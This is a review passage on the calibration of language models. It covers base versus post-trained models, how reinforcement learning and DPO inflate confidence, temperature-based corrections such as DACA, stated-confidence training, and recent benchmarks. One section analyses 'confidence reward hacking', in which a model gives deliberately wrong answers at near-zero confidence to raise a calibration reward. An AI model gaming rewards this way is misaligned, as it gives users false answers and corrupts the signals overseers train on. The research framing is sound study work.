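Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation for semantic calibration. They trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers to GSM8K questions before it wrote anything. They did this for all three response styles, which gave 15 combinations. Calibration error was higher where the distribution was harder for the add-on to learn, as the theory predicts. But the evidence comes from one model family and one dataset, and the poorly calibrated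 cases were mostly those with written-out reasoning.

### What written-out reasoning does

Base models became underconfident on both mathematical datasets when they reasoned in writing. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 contain different mistakes, the most common answer is right, but its share, which is taken as the model's confidence, is only 60%. If this happens on almost every problem, the model has an accuracy near 100% with a confidence of 60%.

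The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject doesn't explain the miscalibration. The theory of local loss optimality allows calibration to fail when a model works through a problem before answering, because the working leads to better answers than the model could have predicted at the start. But the theory doesn't explain why base models should be underconfident.

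Post-trained models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. If 60% of such a model's answers agree, a user can't know whether to adjust that figure up or down without testing the model on similar problems.

### Why size helps on some tests but not others

Kadavath et al. and Zhu et al. found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran et al. found no correlation between calibration error and accuracy in base models that answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details.

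Both results can be true because the tests require different skills. To answer a lettered question, a model has to connect each letter with the text of an option and then divide its probability among the letters. Small models do this poorly, as Pythia's near-chance accuracy on MMLU shows, and larger ones do it imperfectly. Semantic calibration requires only that a model predict its own answers, which even small models can often do. A model with little factual knowledge may give widely varying answers and so have suitably low confidence.

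Pythia's results on ordinary text fit this explanation, because size made little difference on the task closest to pretraining. Its results on Wikipedia entities are harder to explain, because larger models were clearly better calibrated even though that task also involved predicting familiar kinds of text. But names are a small share of tokens, so a small model could be miscalibrated on them and still be well calibrated on text as a whole.

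### Why rewards can make a model overconfident

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even when the reward depends only on giving right answers. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, on which answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. Now suppose that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing. If the model chooses A with probability p, its average reward is

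0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

This is highest when p is 1, so the model does best by always answering A, although A is right only 70% of the time.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the probabilities from going all the way to 100%. With the standard penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, the best choice between two answers is

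new log-odds = old log-odds + (difference in average reward) ÷ β,

where the log-odds of p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) and β is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the effect with β set to one third, starting from a calibrated model, and what happens when a temperature of 2.5 is then applied.

| Calibrated probability | After reward training | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62% | 55% |
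| 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |

A single temperature almost restores the original probabilities here, which may help explain why the same approach worked for Anthropic's models. In real training, human raters reward qualities other than correctness, and their preferences need not shift every probability by a similar factor. DPO has no separate reward model, but it is derived from the same penalised objective, so it can exaggerate confidence in the same way.

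Supervised fine-tuning has no such built-in tendency, because log loss still penalises a probability of 90% where 70% is right. A model can therefore stay calibrated on text that resembles its fine-tuning examples, but it may lose calibration on other text, as LLaMA-7B did.

### Which stage of post-training does the damage

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, to test three successive stages of models that the Allen Institute for AI had built from Llama-3.1-8B.

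| Stages completed | ECE |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 0.251 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.252 |

The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. It hardly changed the ECE, but the model was already very overconfident, so the result doesn't show how this kind of reinforcement learning would affect a calibrated model.

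An ECE of 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning is already high compared with three other base models that Luo and colleagues tested on MedMCQA, which had ECEs between 0.044 and 0.095. Supervised fine-tuning probably worsened calibration somewhat here, as it did in the LLaMA-7B experiments, and DPO worsened it further. Supervised fine-tuning did better in the Mistral-7B comparison, but that comparison measured agreement among sampled answers instead of letter probabilities.

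Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL instruction-tuning" in their November 2025 abstract, but broadened this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in their abstract for ICLR 2026. The broader wording fits the evidence better, since DPO isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense and supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration.

Zhu and colleagues' finding that human-feedback training preserved calibration remains an exception. Light training could explain it, as could a strong penalty, since a large β in the formula above leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

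*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that language models are miscalibrated even in simple settings where numbers in the prompt determine the right probabilities. If a story mentions a fair coin, for example, a model should give "heads" and "tails" equal probability, but one trained to predict what people write might still favour one.

### Overconfident models that still rank their answers

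Post-training can make a model's confidence levels inaccurate even while its more confident answers remain more likely to be correct. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two wordings of the instructions and no demonstrations. It measured the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose, and most of the models were clearly overconfident.

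They didn't measure base models, so they rely on Kadavath and colleagues for the conclusion that fine-tuning caused the miscalibration. But their own results show that a chat model's probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Among the ten most accurate models, AUROC was significantly better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and wording.

To see whether this was useful, Plaut and colleagues let the models decline to answer when their confidence was below a threshold. They chose each model's threshold using only 20 labelled questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and declining scored zero. The table shows the points per 100 questions for some of the models.

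| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score when answering everything | Score with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | −29.4 | −1.5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gained much more because its confidence was a better indicator of which answers were wrong. Mistral would have scored higher by declining every question, despite its seemingly large improvement. When the penalty for a wrong answer was only one point, the threshold made little or no difference to the most accurate models' scores.

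More accurate models had higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21 and not statistically significant. Plaut and colleagues conclude that ranking should improve as chat models become more capable, but calibration should not. The evidence for the calibration claim is weaker, because with only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is roughly −0.67 to 0.36. Luo and colleagues found that ECE did fall with size in the post-trained model families they tested on MedMCQA.

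Other measurements support the result about ranking. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports AUROCs on MMLU of 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for Google's PaLM 2, although the models answered only 63% and 51% of the questions correctly.

### Using the base model to repair confidence

Since the ranking often survives, a temperature can correct much of the overconfidence. The usual way to choose the temperature requires questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues developed a method called DACA that uses the base model instead:

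1. Give the same unlabelled questions to the base model and the post-trained model.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models choose the same answer.
3. Find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.
4. Apply this temperature to all the post-trained model's answers.

The method leaves out questions on which the two models choose different answers, because the base model's confidence is then in another answer. Suppose the base model gives A 60% and B 20%, while the post-trained model chooses B with 95% confidence. If post-training has improved the model, B may well be right, and 20% would be too low. Luo and colleagues prove that the best-fitting temperature for a question is infinite when the base model gives the post-trained model's answer less than an equal share of the probability (25% with four options). Including many such questions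 would make the post-trained model underconfident.

The table compares DACA with a temperature fitted to labelled questions. The figures are averages over the 57 subjects in MMLU.

| Post-trained model | ECE without correction | With DACA | With labelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
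| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as the labelled method, which had few labelled questions per subject. Some of the remaining error may be due to chance, since each subject has few questions. A perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance alone if its answers to a subject of average size were spread evenly over ten bins. Real models' confidences are less evenly spread, so the effect is probably smaller.

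The base model can come from a different developer than the post-trained model. Luo and colleagues used Google's Gemma-3-12B base model to correct OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA, and the ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070. With two other base models, it fell to 0.078 and 0.080. The method can therefore be used with commercial systems whose base versions are unavailable, if the developer supplies token probabilities.

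DACA also depends on the base model being calibrated on the questions at hand. Even then, an answer is more likely to be right when the two models agree on it, so the base model's confidence may be too low on the questions DACA keeps. The resulting temperature could then be slightly too high for those questions but still too low for the ones DACA leaves out, where the post-trained model is probably wrong more often.

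Tan, Yang and colleagues also found in *BaseCal* that base models often stay well calibrated where their post-trained versions are severely overconfident. Their simplest method feeds the post-trained model's response into the base model and uses the average probability of the response's tokens as the confidence. This keeps the post-trained model's answers but requires running the base model on every response, whereas DACA needs it only to choose the temperature. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes another correction that leaves the post-trained model's weights unchanged. It also warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

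## Models trained to state their confidence, and systems in use

Most people who use a language model never see its token probabilities. Any confidence they see is a percentage or phrase that the model has written. Pretraining gives much less reason to expect calibration in these statements than in token probabilities, because log loss measures how well the model predicts whether a person wrote "90%" at that point in the text, not whether the claim was true.

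### Why calibrated tokens needn't give calibrated percentages

In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4 for probabilities on 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market. GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time.

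The commenter Tao Lin replied that chat models predict with poor calibration, while base models are sometimes perfectly calibrated. This seemed natural to dynomight, since one might expect training that calibrates single tokens to calibrate a written percentage too. Another commenter, Sune, disagreed. Sune argued that if a model continues a story about an event many times, the share of continuations in which the event happens should be calibrated, as long as the stories in the training data aren't biased towards certain endings. But a number that the model writes would be calibrated only if the people who wrote the training data made calibrated predictions, which Sune thought very unlikely. Sune persuaded dynomight.

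If people write "I'm 90% sure" about claims that are true 75% of the time, a model that predicts their text perfectly will do the same. Its token probabilities are calibrated, and no change could lower its log loss, but its stated confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

A third commenter, justinpombrio, added that people may round their probabilities to the nearest 10%, and that a model would copy this. Rounding is probably less harmful than overconfidence. If the claims that people call 70% likely have true probabilities spread evenly between 65% and 75%, then 70% of them are true, and rounding loses only detail. It damages calibration mainly at the ends of the scale, where 97% becomes 100%.

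A model that imitated people's confidence would be miscalibrated even if people were perfectly calibrated, because different questions are hard for models and for people. Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on multiplication problems such as 2 × 3 × 7. A person's confidence on such a problem would be far too high for GPT-3.

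GPT-4's forecasts don't test this argument, because OpenAI had post-trained the model. Better evidence comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which asked the base model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and write its confidence in each answer. On questions that required combining several documents, its ECE was 0.53. Yet base models from the same family were usually well calibrated when Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among the models' direct answers. The imitation argument predicts this difference, though the comparison isn't controlled, because the questions and prompts also differed.

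### Teaching GPT-3 to write its confidence

Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning can teach a model to write a more useful confidence. They used the GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a test of their own, CalibratedMath, which has 21 kinds of arithmetic task. They split these into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format, and trained the model on a group called Add-subtract, which also includes rounding and number sequences. They then tested it on two other groups:

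- Multiply-divide, which has questions with one right answer, such as the remainder when 515 is divided by 8;
- Multi-answer, which has questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100.

To make the training labels, Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 100 random questions from each sub-task and used its accuracy as the confidence label. If it got 59 right, all 100 answers were labeled "59%", including the 41 wrong ones. This produced about 10,000 examples. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can be poor for individual questions. For example, the answer 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low confidence because GPT-3 gets most products of two-digit numbers wrong. In a second version, instead of a percentage, the model wrote one of five words, each standing for a range of 20 percentage points.

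Training was limited to one epoch to prevent overfitting, and was stopped after about 2,700 examples, roughly a quarter of the set. With more training, the model's confidence moved closer to the labels, but its Brier score on individual training questions stopped improving or got worse.

GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so only its confidence could change. Its median accuracy across sub-tasks was 21% on Add-subtract and 65% on Multi-answer. To be calibrated on Multi-answer, the model therefore had to state much higher confidence than it usually did in training.

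The researchers compared stated confidence with two methods based on token probabilities. The first used the normalised probability of GPT-3's answer and needed no training. The second resembled P(True), except that they fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict whether its answer was right. They also included a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence, set to the value that scored best on the training set. The calibration error in the table is like ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

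| Confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated as a word | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Trained probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
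| Constant from training | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence did best on Multi-answer, where each question has several right answers, so the probability of one answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. On Multiply-divide, both token-based methods did better than stated confidence.

The constant's scores imply that GPT-3 answered about 58% of the Multi-answer questions and 18% of the Multiply-divide questions correctly. A forecaster who knew these rates and always gave them as its confidence would have Brier scores of about 0.244 and 0.146. GPT-3's stated numbers beat that forecaster only on Multi-answer, and its stated words only on Multiply-divide. The standard is demanding, since the fine-tuned model had no information about its accuracy on the new tasks, but the comparison shows that its calibration was moderate at best.

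The choice of training set also mattered. When Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide instead, the Brier scores on Multi-answer were 0.363 for confidence stated in numbers and 0.305 for confidence stated in words, both worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. The new training set contained hardly any confidences above 50%, and the fine-tuned model seemed to write only percentages that appeared in its training data.

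### Few-shot confidence and the source of GPT-3's estimates

Fine-tuning may not have been necessary. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with between 1 and 50 labelled examples in the prompt, drawing a new set for each question. GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated with few examples, began to improve at 25, and was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model at 50. But they measured confidence as a weighted average of the five most likely confidence tokens instead of using the one GPT-3 would have written, so a user reading its output might have seen worse calibration. When the examples were the same for every question, GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the last one, similar to the recency bias in classification.

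The researchers also asked whether the fine-tuned model used information about its own ability or something simpler. Two results suggest that it was not just writing out its token probabilities. Its stated confidence did much better than the answer's probability on Multi-answer, and the errors of the two methods were only moderately correlated across sub-tasks on Multiply-divide.

The model could also have learned surface cues, such as giving lower confidence for longer numbers. To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier scores were 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide. Both were worse than the scores for either version of stated confidence, though only by 0.007 for stated words on Multi-answer.

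A third test used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. A linear classifier given GPT-3's embeddings of each question and answer had a Brier score of 0.140 on Multiply-divide, clearly better than the surface cues. This suggests that GPT-3 already had relevant information before the confidence training. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for another purpose, and Lin and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

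The training labels limit this conclusion further. They were averages for each sub-task, so training never rewarded GPT-3 for separating right answers from wrong ones within a sub-task. The model may mainly have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. That is still information about its own ability, but it is less specific than whether a particular answer is right.

### Asking chat models for a number

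Post-training often makes token probabilities overconfident, but it doesn't necessarily do the same to stated confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked five chat models for their best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was right. They also asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and used the most probable one. They compared the stated probabilities from both methods with agreement among ten sampled answers, because most of the models didn't provide token probabilities.

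The table gives the ECE on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

| Model | TriviaQA: agreement | TriviaQA: one guess | TriviaQA: four guesses | SciQ: agreement | SciQ: one guess | SciQ: four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
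| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

On TriviaQA, asking for a single probability lowered the ECE of every model. On SciQ, it helped little or made calibration worse, and most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues compare this with a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. On TruthfulQA, asking for four guesses also gave the lowest errors of the three methods, but the ECE was still about 0.2 or more for every model.

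The comparison is somewhat biased towards stated confidence, because the largest share among ten samples tends to overstate agreement. This bias probably isn't the main explanation for the result, since doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 Turbo brought no meaningful improvement.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number mostly improved the scale of the confidence rather than the ranking of answers by confidence. On SciQ, the ranking of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers was about equally good with all three methods. Fitting a single temperature to its one-guess probabilities lowered their ECE from 0.234 to 0.084, so its overconfidence was fairly uniform.

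The wording of the request also affected calibration. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for its answer first and its confidence in a second message, the ECE on SciQ rose from 0.234 to 0.340. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help. They also let it express confidence in phrases such as "likely". Converting these to percentages using a survey of 123 people gave an ECE of 0.166. The ECE fell to 0.064 when they instead replaced each phrase with the model's actual accuracy on other questions where it had used that phrase. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore used words such as "likely" for different probabilities than the people in the survey did.

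### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward calibration directly if the reward includes a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues used

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. Suppose the model's best answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right.

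| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The average reward is highest when the model states 70%. If the reward depended only on correctness, all four rows would average 0.70, and stating confidence accurately would not increase the reward.

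Training on the Brier score alone could instead encourage a model to give wrong answers deliberately. A model that stated 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would lose 0.21 on average, but it would lose nothing by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence. The combined reward removes this incentive. An answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, earns p² on average, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most.

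Combining the correctness reward with log loss instead of the Brier score can favor deliberate mistakes. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence earns about zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and report that it happened selectively on practical datasets. They also prove that Damani's reward is vulnerable to it if the Brier term has more weight than the correctness term. If the Brier term has double weight, any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right earns less on average than a deliberate mistake.

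*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies a logarithmic scoring rule to the model's confidence in an answer it has already given, so the model can't raise its reward on that question by changing the answer.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above the threshold t. A model that states 70% confidence in effect answers at every threshold below 70% and declines at the rest. Damani's reward is a weighted average of the scores at all thresholds, with more weight on the lower ones.

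Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that lacked some of the documents needed to answer the questions. They tested it on held-out questions of the same kind and on six other datasets, including TriviaQA, SimpleQA and school mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
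| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After the model was trained only for correctness, its ECE equaled the share of wrong answers on HotpotQA and on the other tests, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. Its AUROC of 0.50 means its confidence was also no help in finding errors. The calibration reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tests, with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA.

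The trained model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. A model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even with such an analysis, so the reward improved calibration much more than the analysis did.

An ECE of 0.21 on the other tests is still high. Damani and colleagues also found that when the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question from these tests, its stated confidences often added up to more than 100%. These experiments used a small model, and they don't show whether developers train commercial systems this way.

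### Recent systems on very hard questions

Developers and researchers often report stated confidence on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions. Models are asked to give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, as they are in SimpleQA, which uses short factual questions. The score is a root-mean-square calibration error. All the models in the original paper were poorly calibrated, and in September 2025 Kalai and colleagues noted that most had errors above 70%.

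Some of the measured error comes from mistakes in the test. *HLE-Verified* (February 2026) corrected questions and reference answers and reported results using the same kind of request. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% on the full set, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, its accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9%, and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. In each case, accuracy and error add up to between 93% and 97%, as they would if the model stated about 95% confidence on nearly every question. The corrections lowered the measured error without changing the model's behaviour, but most of the error remained.

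Kalai and colleagues caution against using calibration error to measure how often a model states falsehoods, because a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra about its ability to resolve 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model substantially overestimated that ability, but its confidence was still useful for ranking which conjectures to try. These judgements were about problems still to be solved, so they are closer to P(IK) than to confidence in a finished answer.

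### Recent systems on other tests

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, published a broader comparison in July 2026. They asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had each model give a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

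Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting and 0.141 at its low one. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

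ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, so always stating that figure would have given it a score of 0.143. The volunteer got 70.5% right, for which the equivalent is 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore added much more information about which answers were right, even though the final scores were nearly equal.

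Some models were underconfident, including Claude Opus 4.6 on all four kinds of question. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the strongest models often stated 25% but were right considerably more often. Refusals also affected some scores, because the benchmark replaced each one with a random answer at 25% confidence. Most refusals came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models that declined to quote copyrighted books.

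On image questions, calibration differed sharply between models released or tested only weeks apart. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (August 2026) compared mean stated confidence with balanced accuracy, which gives real and generated portraits equal weight. Most models in its June group were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had a mean confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. In the July group, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.1 percentage points, although overconfidence on some portraits can cancel out underconfidence on others in such an average. The best July model was only 12.4 percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

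*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six laboratories, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Its September 2026 results include 167 wrong answers from a condition with buried evidence, of which 120 had a stated confidence above 80% and only 15 had one below 50%. This count alone doesn't prove miscalibration, since a calibrated model also makes some mistakes with high confidence. The paper also reports that answers given with 90–100% confidence were right far less often than that.

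People don't always do better than models, but their errors can differ. *GRACE* (February 2025), a quiz benchmark, gives clues one at a time and compares when people and models are confident enough to answer. Even the strongest models tested were less confident than people when right and more confident when wrong. As more clues appeared, people who knew the answer became more likely to give it, while models became less likely to.

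### What users infer from an answer

A calibrated model doesn't help its users if its answers all sound equally certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of whether the models were right. The 301 participants saw a question, the model's answer and usually an explanation, but no probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The study measured internal confidence as the probability the model gave to its answer letter for MMLU, and as P(True) for trivia.

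With ordinary explanations, the participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Their estimates were also much worse calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and on the MMLU questions the estimates were mostly too high. The researchers had chosen questions from across the range of internal confidence, so low-confidence answers were more common than in the full tests.

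In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to begin by saying that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanation. Participants gave lower estimates when a model expressed doubt. They also trusted longer explanations more, although these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases where a participant saw an unsure answer when internal confidence was low, a somewhat sure one when it was intermediate, or a sure one when it was high. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. But participants' own answers to the MMLU questions were no more accurate, probably because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model.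 Recognising a doubtful answer helps most when a user can look up the answer or ask someone else.

A provider could also display a probability from a separate predictor, but the predictor has to be calibrated within different groups of answers as well as on average. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from computer security questions, on which a predictor's estimates of 70–80% looked accurate overall. Users would have seen about the same probability for all of these answers, but only 50.0% were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest.
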